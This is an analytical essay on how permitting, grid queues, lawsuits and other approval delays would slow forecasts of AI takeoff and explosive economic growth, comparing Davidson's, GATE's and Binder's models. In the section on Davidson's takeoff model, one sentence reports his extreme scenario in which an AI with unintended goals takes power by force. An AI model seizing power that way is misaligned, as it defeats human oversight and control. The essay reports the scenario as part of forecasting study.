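# Regulatory and Political Delays in Models of AI Takeoff and Explosive Growth

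## What takeoff forecasts predict and where permission to build enters

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the economy accelerate sharply. Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last and how fast the economy would grow during it vary widely, but in some of them the stock of factories, power plants and robots doubles every year or so. Today, anyone building a factory or a power plant needs land, a zoning decision, environmental permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and neighbors, courts and elected councils can slow or stop the project. How much this would affect a takeoff depends on what the forecasts predict and which steps require permission.

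### What the forecasts measure

To time a takeoff, forecasters have to choose a start and an end. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritized it. The median takeoff in his simulations lasted about three years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses milestones such as fully automated coding and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

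Both approaches forecast the timing of AI's capabilities. Davidson distinguishes this from the takeoff of AI's actual impact, which he expects to be slower in most cases because people will be cautious about deploying AI, though AI well above human intelligence might overcome these delays. Permit requirements mostly affect AI's impact, but they can also slow the growth of its capabilities, since training and running AI takes data centers, which need permits to be built.

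In a software-only takeoff, AI improves its own algorithms, and the better AI then does more research to improve them further. This loop runs on existing computing hardware, so it needs no new construction. Davidson thought that once AI matched human professionals at cognitive work, developers could run enough copies to multiply the labor going into AI software more than tenfold, and that algorithmic efficiency might then double within a month.

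In an industrial explosion, production accelerates because AI-run machines can build more machines without human labor. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, calls rough, gives reasons to expect this to begin later than the software loop and to run more slowly. A developer can copy a trained AI system millions of times at once, whereas a new factory takes one to two years to build. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Forethought estimates that a doubling would take about one year with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labor to run the machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other and similarly estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly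 every year.

Economists usually measure growth by the value of output, and "explosive growth" is defined this way too. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, set the threshold at 30% a year for the whole world economy, ten times the rate of about 3% that has held since 1900. Because growth compounds, an economy with an output of 100 would reach 134 after ten years at 3% a year, but nearly 1,400 at 30%. It would double in about 23 years at the lower rate and in a little over two and a half years at the higher one. (For a yearly growth rate *g*, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).) Davidson illustrates the difference with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

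Physical output and GDP can grow at different rates. Binder does not try to convert his figures for physical output into GDP, because goods that machines make in such quantities would become extremely cheap. A yearly doubling of robots and steel therefore does not mean that GDP grows 100% a year.

Some economic thinkers doubt that growth could reach 30%. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) attributes long-run living standards mainly to technology and institutions, and treats adding machines and workers, including AI workers, as having diminishing returns. On that view, the rules under which people build are part of what makes an economy productive.

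### One factory, from decision to first output

A hypothetical company already has AI that can run every machine in a plant and robots that can do construction work. It decides to build a factory that makes more robots.

The company needs a site. AI can compare thousands of parcels of land in an afternoon, but a person or robot still has to drill into the soil and test it, and the owner has to agree to sell. If the best parcel is farmland on the edge of a town and the local plan reserves it for farming, the company also has to ask the council to rezone it. Rezoning involves a public hearing and a vote, but no physical work.

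Environmental review combines fieldwork with administrative procedure. Surveyors measure groundwater and count breeding birds, and if the birds breed only in spring, the count has to wait until then, however fast the surveyors work. An agency then publishes its findings, takes comments and decides.

Connecting to the grid is more complicated. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes the procedure for data centers, which would be much the same for a large factory. The developer notifies the grid operator, who clarifies the plans and works toward an agreement. The operator calculates available capacity by subtracting what other customers have already secured from the load that lines and substations can carry without overheating. Capacity has traditionally gone to whoever wins approval first. If too little remains, somebody must build new lines, and that second project needs its own land, materials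 and studies of its economic and environmental effects. The factory then depends on a sequence of permissions for which the company may not be the applicant. Some finished data centers already lack power for this reason. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures of one to three years for a data center and 5 to 15 years for new grid infrastructure, so a single grid project can take longer than the entire seven-year electrification in Davidson's example.

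A residents' group may sue at any point after the agency's decision, perhaps arguing that the review overlooked the town's water supply. If it does, a judge decides whether work can continue during the case.

Abundant robot labor helps most during construction, the main physical stage, which covers the foundations, frame, wiring and machinery. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series behind his shorter article, cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which was built in 168 days, and supposes that robot crews working around the clock could cut the usual time to three to six months. Inspectors still have to approve the building as it goes up. Before the first robots come off the line, the company also has to install and calibrate the machines and obtain permission to operate, which is an administrative step rather than physical work.

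This factory involved two kinds of delay. The construction lag is the time between committing materials to the project and starting production. The approval delay is the time the company spent waiting for permission to build or operate. The two can overlap, since a company can order machinery while its application is pending, so adding them together would overstate the total. Automation affects them differently. AI can draft an application overnight, and officials could use AI to read it just as quickly. But hearings, comment periods and court dates are scheduled around people, partly to give them time to object.

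The new robots can now build two more factories, each of which needs a site, a hearing, a review and a place in the queue for a grid connection. The approval delay, a nuisance that an ordinary company faces once per project, would recur with every doubling in an industrial explosion.

The imagined factory's obstacles resemble those that builders already face. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) lists grid queues, permitting, water use, land and local political opposition as bottlenecks for data centers. Brookings' *How Advanced Industrial Zones can help states thrive in the electro-industrial economy* describes permitting and governance bottlenecks in American clean-electricity construction.

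### Four ways in which rules and opposition act

"Regulation would slow it down" can mean at least four things, with very different consequences for an industry trying to double every year.

| Form | The single factory | The industry |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of fixed length | Opens later than it could have | Still compounds, but more slowly |
| A limit on approvals per year | Opens once it gets one of the year's places | Grows by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth falls |
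| An outright refusal | Never opens on that site | Moves elsewhere, or stops if everyone refuses |
| An added cost | Opens on time at a higher price | Still compounds, with less left over to reinvest |

A limit on approvals per year slows growth differently from a fixed wait for each approval, and this difference is the easiest to miss. If 100 robot factories exist and the authorities have an approval capacity of 100 more each year, the stock doubles in the first year. By the start of the tenth year there are 1,000 factories, so the next 100 approvals add only 10%. Building faster doesn't change this. With a fixed wait, the number of new factories each year can keep rising with the number of existing ones, because every applicant gets an answer after the same interval however many apply.

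To an applicant, a limit on how many projects can be processed each year looks like a fixed wait. A company in a grid queue experiences a wait, and a researcher who surveys such companies will record its length in months. But the queue exists because the operator can study and connect only so many projects a year, so if applications double, the wait lengthens. A forecaster who treats today's average wait as fixed misses this limit and will predict compounding growth where growth should be closer to linear.

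The effect of a refusal depends on whether other places give permission. Binder argues that if one American state keeps the robots out, building moves to another. For the company in the example, losing the vote on the farmland may then mean waiting another year and settling for a second-best site. In national figures, that refusal would look like a delay with some extra cost. A refusal that held everywhere would limit how far the whole process could go. A lawsuit would only delay the company if it won, but would prevent it from using the site if it lost.

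A delay can be converted into a cost, which is the form economists find easiest to handle. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) multiplies the number of chips at a site by the hours they stand idle before it opens and the hourly price of renting one. With 100,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, a year's delay costs about $1.75 billion. A developer can use this figure to decide how much to pay for speed, for instance by building its own power supply, but it does not help a forecaster predict what happens when no payment will buy an earlier date.

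Estimates for the whole economy have a similar limit. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) cites a model by Coffey and colleagues in which accumulated regulation has reduced US growth by roughly 0.8 percentage points since 1980, mainly by distorting investment. That is a large reduction relative to 3% growth but a trivial one relative to 30%. Rules would matter so little in a takeoff only if they kept reducing growth by about the same amount. The estimate comes from an economy in which firms were not trying to double their factories every year, so it does not show how approval offices would handle such an attempt.

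A forecaster has to know what form regulation takes before saying whether a result holds under it. The description of Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, mentions roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". That may well be right if heavy regulation makes factories more expensive, but annual doubling cannot last for long if it means a fixed number of permits a year.

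### Four ways in which forecasts treat them

Forecasts also differ in where they put the problem, if they put it anywhere.

Some models include a parameter for regulation. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), the costs of producing and checking new knowledge include regulatory compliance, and a parameter θ sets how steeply these costs rise as knowledge accumulates. The costs dampen growth if they rise faster than ideas arrive, but growth accelerates without bound if ideas outpace them. This is the most useful treatment because readers who disagree with the value can change it. However, it covers only one of the four forms, an added cost, and θ combines regulation with other frictions. Similarly, *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, includes adjustment costs that make it expensive to expand capital quickly, but it doesn't distinguish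 a shortage of permits from a shortage of cranes.

Other forecasts treat regulation as a reason to lower the probability of explosive growth. In his 2021 report, Davidson listed the chance that people will "choose to grow slowly and sustainably" among his reasons for doubt, and estimated a probability of at least 10% for explosive growth this century. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judged it "unlikely" that regulation of AI training and deployment would block explosive growth. Their judgment concerned rules about AI itself, not other permissions such as zoning approval for a robot factory. Estimates like these can account for the chance that regulators refuse permission outright, but they don't show how much later or slower explosive growth would be if regulators only delayed it.

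A forecast can instead explicitly assume that there are no such obstacles. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* sets aside "possible human bottlenecks to acceleration, such as regulation or conflict" and examines how fast progress could go without them. This is fine as long as anyone who cites the result also mentions this assumption.

The remaining forecasts omit permission to build and do not comment on the omission. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows time for transport, installation, commissioning and construction, but none for approval. Forethought mentions in passing that the rollout of AI-directed human labor will depend partly on regulation, but its estimate of the robots' doubling time includes no term for regulation.

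The same author can treat delay in more than one way, so the calculation and the surrounding prose are worth reading separately. In a magazine article, Binder writes that regulations "will undoubtedly slow deployment" but argues that they are very unlikely to stop it, and he leaves the yearly doubling unchanged. In 2023 Davidson stated that his model ignored the lag between developing AI and deploying it, then lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% on his own judgment. That adjustment covered the time needed to bring AI into AI research, move workers between tasks and gather data. It did not cover an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution, and he made no separate allowance for the time needed to get a building approved.

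## Economy-wide growth models: which contain a term for regulation

Economic growth models are equations for how an economy turns inputs such as labor, machines and ideas into output, and part of that output into more inputs. Two large simulations of AI's effect on growth, Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE, have no parameter for approval delay, but both include other frictions that could partly stand in for one. These frictions may be an adequate substitute at today's growth rates, but at the growth rates of a takeoff they would behave very differently from real approval delays.

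### How output feeds back into growth

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), the full report behind his 30% threshold, describes the two feedback loops that drive most of these models. In the first, new ideas raise output, the extra output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Davidson credits this loop with the acceleration of growth over the past 10,000 years. It stopped working around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI that could do both research and production work would restore the loop, because an economy can spend its extra output on more AI systems.

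In the second loop, capital (machines and buildings) produces output, and people invest some of that output in more capital. This loop normally weakens because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. If machines can do the workers' jobs, the loop doesn't have to weaken.

The simplest model of the capital loop is *Y* = *AK*, where output *Y* is proportional to the capital stock *K*. If people invest a share *s* of output and a fraction *δ* of capital wears out each year, both capital and output grow at the constant rate *sA* − *δ*. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses an approximation of this kind, counting robots and data centers as part of capital, and shows that growth becomes explosive if *A* rises with output. Each round of investment then makes the next more productive, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

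No step in these loops requires permission, and in the simple version investment becomes working capital immediately. If every investment instead had to wait a fixed time for approval, output over the next such period would depend only on projects already in the queue. Because that queue is finite, output couldn't become infinite at any date, however short the wait. A fixed wait therefore removes the mathematical singularity, which Davidson lists among the objections to such models, but growth could still become explosive, accelerating past 30% a year.

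Models fitted to historical data reflect past obstacles to building, since these affected how fast output grew. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and the curve reaches infinity by 2047 when extended. But growth of 30% a year has no precedent in those data, so they can't show how permit offices would cope with it. Davidson accounts for people choosing slower growth when he estimates probabilities, but not in the feedback loops.

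A survey of growth models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek covers AI's effects on both production and research. Growth from accumulating machines depends more on permission than growth from better technology, because it needs new sites in every round, while better technology can also get more out of existing sites. For the economy at large, GATE models only growth from accumulation. It holds general productivity constant, and its designers cite Trammell and Korinek on the effects this leaves out.

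### Davidson's takeoff model: a lag for chips, none for deployment

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI's abilities depend on the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of the three factors add together. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. As training runs grow, AI takes over more of the work of improving algorithms, designing chips and producing goods. This raises all three growth rates and makes the next training run larger. With his best-guess inputs, crossing the gap would take about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it.

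Davidson's model includes several sources of friction. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating others, and some tasks always need physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labor with no additional equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold. He also includes a delay between designing a better chip and producing it, because manufacturers may have to upgrade or build a fab (a chip factory). A modeler could lengthen this construction lag to allow for permits.

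Davidson may already be assuming unusual political support in one of his inputs. In his model, worldwide spending on AI chips doubles about every three years once investors and governments recognize AI's potential, a rate he bases partly on how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. Governments at war want munitions plants and can remove obstacles to building them, but chip factories in peacetime may not get the same support.

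Davidson mentions regulation when discussing the deployment lag that his model omits, which he expects to matter little for AI research and chip production. Neither is customer-facing, so he thinks both face "fewer regulations" and less backlash from people who distrust AI. That is a good reason to expect few obstacles to using AI in an existing chip factory, but it doesn't apply to getting permission to build a new one. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey (2021) blames permitting for part of the slow pace of American fab construction. The average time from the start of construction to production in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s.

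The missing lags affect the model's economic results most. In the median simulation, world output doubles every 0.7 years by the time AI is a year away from being able to automate all cognitive tasks. Davidson warns that this is probably too fast.

Adding an adoption lag, the time between AI becoming able to do a job and organizations using it for that job, would correct some of this. But it would be a poor substitute for approval delay, which recurs with every new factory. If hospitals take five years to start using an AI system, the benefits arrive five years late, and the lag has no further effect after that.

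Lags can also make a takeoff more sudden if they are longer for weaker AI than for stronger AI, as Davidson expects. If regulators hold back the first widely useful systems for six years but allow much better ones after one year, their economic effects will arrive five years closer together than the systems did. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case, in which regulations prevent almost all economic effects until an AI with goals its developers did not intend takes power by force.

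### GATE: paying more to build faster

In GATE, investment increases computing power, which allows more automation. Automation raises output, part of which is reinvested. Once AI can do every task, the economy can accumulate labor as it does machinery, and growth approaches the *AK* pattern.

The friction that most resembles approval delay is the adjustment cost of building quickly. For ordinary capital, total spending in a year is

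*I* + *aI*² / (2*K*)

where *I* is the capital added, *K* is the existing stock and *a* is an adjustment time, one year by default. Adding 10% to the stock costs 5% more than the plain price of the machines and buildings, and adding 100% costs 50% more. (GATE's documentation gives the loss as around 70% for an economy that spends the value of its whole capital stock in one year. The equation implies that about 73% of the money would become capital and 27% would go to adjustment costs.) Computing hardware has a much steeper penalty. At the default values, adding 10% costs about a third more than the plain price, and adding 100% costs ten times as much.

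A higher adjustment cost could represent some effects of approval delay, because a company in a hurry may hire more lawyers, buy spare sites in case one falls through, or build its own power plant to avoid the grid queue. In GATE, however, enough money always speeds up a project, and the model does not include councils that refuse regardless of price.

The surcharge also depends on the ratio of new capital to existing capital. Once the capital stock has grown tenfold, the economy can add ten times as much capital each year at the same percentage surcharge, as if permit offices had also grown tenfold. An adjustment cost of this form therefore cannot represent a fixed approval capacity. This is its most important omission, although it matters little until the economy has doubled a few times.

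The default values come from periods of much slower building. GATE's one-year default for ordinary capital draws on estimates from British data for 1970 to 2000, among others. Planning delays probably affected how British firms invested, but those firms were not trying to double their capital every year. The two-year default for computing hardware comes from VerWey's finding that 635 new fabs worldwide took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. VerWey notes that this excludes permitting before construction, so the default mostly reflects construction time, although rules that slowed work on site would have lengthened it.

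GATE also has an optional input in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources, which the default settings leave out. A user could use it to represent land where authorities allow building. With this input at its maximum weight, and constant returns to all inputs together, doubling all the other inputs would raise output by only about 62%. But this treats the supply of permitted land as fixed forever, whereas councils can vote to rezone more land.

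The model does not represent politics, because a single imagined planner makes every investment decision to maximize the value of people's consumption over time and needs nobody's consent. Users can impose a few policies, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a tax on hardware. For future versions, Epoch AI mentions regulations that could keep AI out of certain occupations, such as lawyer and judge. It also acknowledges that the adjustment costs may not fully capture limits on electricity supply and infrastructure. Approval delay causes some of those limits, but Epoch AI does not list it separately.

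### One slow input can hold back the rest

Approval delay could also enter a growth model as a shortage of one essential input. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, and his co-authors call such inputs weak links: as in a chain, the weakest part limits the whole. GATE and Davidson's model both build on this idea. In the standard equation,

output = (average of *x*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where *x* is the amount of each task that gets done. When ρ is negative, plenty of one task cannot fully make up for too little of another. GATE's default value is −0.65, and Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

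Suppose that approved building sites make up a tenth of the inputs and stay fixed while all the others increase. With ρ at −0.5, the results are:

| Increase in the other inputs | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 times |
| 100 times | 28 times |
| 1,000 times | 61 times |
| Unlimited | 100 times |

If the number of approved sites grew by 3% a year instead, growth in output would eventually fall toward 3%, but a bottleneck like this one could still allow a long period of explosive growth first. Even a 28-fold increase in output takes almost 13 years at 30% growth a year.

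Permission is probably a stricter limit than this example implies. With ρ = −0.5, a company can partly compensate for a shortage of sites by putting more robots on each one. Taller buildings and denser machinery make that realistic up to a point, but a plant without an operating permit produces nothing, however many robots it contains. Representing this would require a far more negative ρ.

The equation gives the same result whether sites are scarce because robots build them slowly or because a council approves them slowly. Researchers can therefore use these models to study regulation without needing a specialized one. They still need separate evidence on how long the shortage would last, because robots improve gradually, while a legislature can add or abolish a permit requirement in a day.

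Some authors do mention regulation as a possible constraint. Davidson's full report, for example, lists regulation and scarce physical equipment as factors that could limit AI's effects more in some domains than in others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies bottleneck reasoning to AI research itself and identifies human researchers as the limiting factor if automation remains incomplete. Even with full automation, both the efficiency and the capability of AI have to keep improving. If doubling cumulative research effort less than doubles either one, that one eventually slows the whole process. Greater efficiency lets a fixed number of chips run more AI researchers, so efficiency could keep improving while permits held up new data centers.

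*Data-Driven Automation* cites a 2025 paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who find that even with weak links, output can become infinite in finite time if capital benefits enough from the growing stock of ideas.

### Yearly limits and organized opposition

The model in *Too fast to adjust* (November 2026) comes closer to the idea of approval capacity. It limits how much of the workforce can adjust to AI in a year, with a reference value of 2.625%. At that rate, half of the workforce would adjust in 19 years. One robustness check lets this limit grow by up to 5% a year, which would shorten the time to about 13 years.

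The same kind of limit could apply to building permits. If authorities could approve 5% more factories each year than the year before, growth in the number of factories would gradually fall to 5% a year, however fast robots built them. A forecaster who predicted yearly doubling would have to explain how approval capacity could double every year.

*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* explicitly includes regulation, but only as compliance costs that rise with the stock of knowledge. Permit queues instead grow with the number of applications, which could rise sharply without any new ideas if robots copied existing factories. Raising the cost parameter would therefore slow research in the model without showing what happens to construction.

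These frictions don't include opposition that a takeoff might provoke. One objection to Davidson's 2023 model is that owners of recently built plants would lobby against technology that made their investments obsolete, and the workers it displaced would resist it too. Together, the two groups could be politically stronger than either alone. The argument is plausible, since owners have money and workers have votes, but it includes no estimate of how much delay they could cause.

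GATE lets users choose whether displaced workers move smoothly into other tasks or leave the workforce permanently, but the workers don't influence the planner's later decisions in either case. A modeler could test the effect of such influence by making approval delay increase with the share of tasks that AI performs, which GATE already calculates.

| Model | Frictions | Treatment of regulation |
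|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2021) | Diminishing returns to research and tasks that resist automation, weighed as objections | A reason to lower the probability of explosive growth; no step in the loops |
| Davidson (2023) | Chip production lag, slow tasks, need for equipment, gradual growth in spending | No deployment lag; expects few regulations in AI research and chip production |
| GATE | Adjustment costs, slow tasks, optional fixed input | No parameter for permits; users can cap training runs or tax hardware |
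| *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* | Costs that rise with the stock of knowledge | Compliance included in those costs |
| *Too fast to adjust* | Yearly limit on adjustment | Limit applies to the workforce; a similar one could represent permits |

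## Models of physical production: construction time counted, permission time left out

Growth models such as GATE measure output by its value and divide capital into one or two broad kinds. Another way to forecast an industrial explosion is to list what factories physically need and work out how fast they could make more factories. Damon Binder has done this in the most detail. His estimate of roughly one doubling a year includes the time needed to build a factory but not the time needed to get a permit for it.

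### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses input-output analysis, a method based on tables of what industries buy from each other, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the government's tables for 2017, which show how many dollars of steel, electricity and every other product go into a dollar of output in each of 398 sectors. Binder combines them with official figures on the equipment and buildings each sector holds and how fast these wear out.

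An invented economy with a single product shows how such figures yield a growth rate. Suppose that producing a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents' worth of machinery. The remaining 45 cents can go into new capital. If it takes 75 cents of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, capital and output can both grow at a rate of 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6 a year. Binder solves the same problem for all the sectors at once:

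*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists each sector's output, *Ax* is the materials the sectors use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow at rate *g*. The highest *g* that any mix of sectors can sustain is the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output and leaves nothing for people to consume.

These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*. A rate of 0.6 means growth of about 82% over a year and a doubling time of just under 14 months.

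Binder first assumes that labor is free. At the current operating hours of American plants, the growth rate is 0.61. Under what he calls emergency utilization, plants run around the clock as in a wartime mobilization, with realistic pauses for maintenance, and the rate rises to 0.85. If no machine ever stopped, it would be 1.38.

He then adds the cost of replacing workers with robots and computing hardware. A $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour almost continuously would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Because robots are so cheap relative to what they produce, adding this cost reduces growth only slightly, to 0.79 at emergency utilization. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, output would still double every year and a half.

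An economy with robot workers would grow faster than today's mostly because it could reinvest more of its output in new factories, which robots would staff. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out capital, since there would be no workers for extra factories.

The fastest-growing economy would also have a very different mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts construction at 19.5% of output, up from 4.7% today, machinery at 17.1%, up from 1.1%, and primary metals at 6.7%, up from 0.6%. Permission would matter more than it does today, because growth would be concentrated in activities that need land, heavy power connections and environmental permits, while services, which mostly need none of these, would shrink as a share of output.

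### What a construction lag costs

A half-built factory ties up steel and concrete but produces nothing. In a slow-growing economy with a 5% cost of capital, a two-year construction lag adds only about 10% to the effective cost of a building. In an economy growing at 80% a year, compounded continuously, the same materials could have multiplied almost fivefold in those two years if companies had used them immediately.

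Binder therefore raises the amount of capital that each sector needs. A dollar of capital that enters service *τ* years late counts as roughly *e*^(*gτ*) dollars. If everything in the economy had the same lag, the growth rate would solve

*g* · *e*^(*gτ*) = *g*₀

where *g*₀ is the rate without a lag. The effect partly limits itself, because a lag slows growth and slower growth makes waiting less costly. For a *g*₀ of 0.79 and a half-year lag, this equation gives 0.59. Binder's full calculation gives 0.58.

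By default, Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment, to cover transport and installation, and six months for structures. He draws on Tesla's 168-day build in Shanghai and the one to two years most factories take for the structures figure. Both lags are his judgments of what is reasonable, and a single very fast car factory is weak evidence about steelworks or power plants.

The six-month average lag assumed for structures is more cautious than it looks, because it corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. A builder commits materials gradually, so the foundations sit unused for the whole construction period while the last machines are used almost as soon as they are installed. The average lag is about half the construction time. Binder thinks robot crews could cut it to two or three months.

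With these lags, and with higher costs for mining and for replacing fossil fuels, the economy grows at 0.59 a year at emergency utilization and doubles in 1.2 years. The table adds his assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption added | Growth rate, current hours | Doubling time (years) | Growth rate, emergency utilization | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
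| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction and equipment lags | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Lags add only about two months to the doubling time at emergency utilization, while consumption adds a year. The last row is an illustration based on a standard economic model of how much people save. Politics could enter this calculation, since Binder notes that political instability might make people value the future less and so invest less.

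Binder also tries lags of up to two years for structures. With an equipment lag of about five weeks and without the extra mining and energy costs, growth falls from 0.75 when structures have no lag to 0.59 at one year and 0.48 at two years. At 0.48, output doubles every 1.4 years, which is shorter than the two-year lag. Companies can achieve this only by starting new buildings before they finish the previous ones. The buildings they start today have to suit an economy about 2.6 times as large as the current one, and the number of sites that are approved and break ground also has to double every 1.4 years.

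These lags exclude approval delay, and how much that matters depends on what companies can do while they wait. A company that could apply years ahead, before it had the steel to build its factories, might lose no time. If it had to keep land or machinery idle while it waited, the approval delay would act like an additional construction lag, and a wait of several years would be longer than any lag Binder tests.

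### From today's economy to the first doubling

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's American economy has too few machine tools and too little metal production to grow that fast, so Binder models the transition separately in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2: Transition Dynamics* (2026). He groups the economy into 71 sectors and imagines a planner who, like the one in GATE, decides where to invest without needing anyone's consent, but who must keep consumption at or above today's level.

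No single date marks the doubling of the whole economy, since machinery and metals double within months and other sectors take years. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure, because everything needs energy. Utilities are also the slowest to expand among the sectors that matter for growth. The table shows how many years their output takes to double at emergency utilization, with the time to quadruple in parentheses:

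| Greatest share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share tested | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

Lags slow the first doubling much more than they slow steady-state growth. At the highest investment share, each month of lag adds about three months to the first doubling. One reason is that the model starts with no projects under way. Another is probably that companies have to expand in stages, each with its own lag. For example, they need more machine tools before they can make the machinery for new power plants. The second doubling is quicker, since by then the economy has most of the heavy industry it needs.

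Binder concludes that the first doubling is unlikely to take much more than seven years unless construction lags are very long or savings very low. Permits could make these lags very long, particularly for electricity. With a half-year lag, the planner in his model doubles all utilities output in about four years. The International Energy Agency estimates that a single new grid project takes longer than that. Factories that generate their own power could avoid some of the wait for the grid, but they would still need permission for the power plants.

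The amount investors put in at the start makes surprisingly little difference to how soon total output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, investors use part of existing output to start a separate automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13% of GDP each year, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Growth inside the automated sector soon outweighs outside investment, so the time to the first doubling depends much more on how fast the sector reproduces itself.

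Political opponents who persuaded most investors to stay away would delay the first doubling by several years but leave the later growth rate unchanged. Making every new factory take longer to open would instead slow each doubling.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for robots

In Forethought's 2025 note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively estimate that the doubling time for robots is on the order of one year, rather than a month or a decade. They used a couple of approaches that were rougher than Binder's, and an estimate this imprecise agrees only loosely with his figure.

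The two analyses differ more on later growth. Binder holds technology fixed, so his growth rate settles at a constant. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to improve, which would shorten each successive doubling. Forethought guesses that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, compared with about two years for computation per dollar of AI chips and a year or less for AI algorithms. As growth sped up, a fixed approval delay would matter more. A one-year wait is about as long as the first doubling, but would be four times as long as a later doubling that took three months.

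They expect physical automation to start later than the software loop partly because cognitive tasks avoid "many tricky real-world frictions". Permits could be among these frictions, but the estimate of a year includes no separate figure for them.

Forethought gives regulation a more definite role in its work on where rapid growth would happen. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers a takeoff that draws on the whole industrial base as well as software and chips. Forethought thinks such a takeoff would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states heavily, because they combine strong industry with more permissive regulation. This implies that rules affect how fast a country can build, in which case estimates of the doubling time should also account for them, at least for countries with stricter rules.

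### What "heavy regulation" could mean

Forethought's description of its July 2026 interview with Binder doesn't define the "heavy regulation" under which output would still double roughly every year. Neither his growth-rate calculation nor his transition model has a variable for regulation, but some of their inputs could represent particular rules, and these give an idea of the restrictions under which growth could continue.

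Climate policy is the clearest case. Binder calculates growth for an economy that runs entirely on clean electricity, which a government could require by banning fossil fuels. At emergency utilization and before accounting for any lags, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, using projected costs for 2030. Output would double about every year and a half. At today's costs, Binder puts the doubling time closer to two years than one.

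Limits on operating hours, for instance to protect neighbors from night noise, would move the economy from emergency utilization toward current hours. With lags included, that lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.5 years. Safety standards that made robots far more expensive would have a similar effect, as the test with tenfold costs shows. The 2017 tables also include some of the cost of existing American rules, because businesses buy legal services and pollution-control equipment.

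The claim is reasonable for rules that raise costs or restrict how plants operate. Any one such rule leaves the doubling time between one and two years, although several together would lengthen it further. The tests don't cover rules that make companies wait years or limit how many projects can start.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. The same argument might apply to permit offices, since a government could hire many more inspectors and planners. They would help with the volume of applications, but the government would have to choose to hire them, and more staff would not shorten a public comment period or settle a lawsuit.

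### Whether the analysis shows that an explosion is likely

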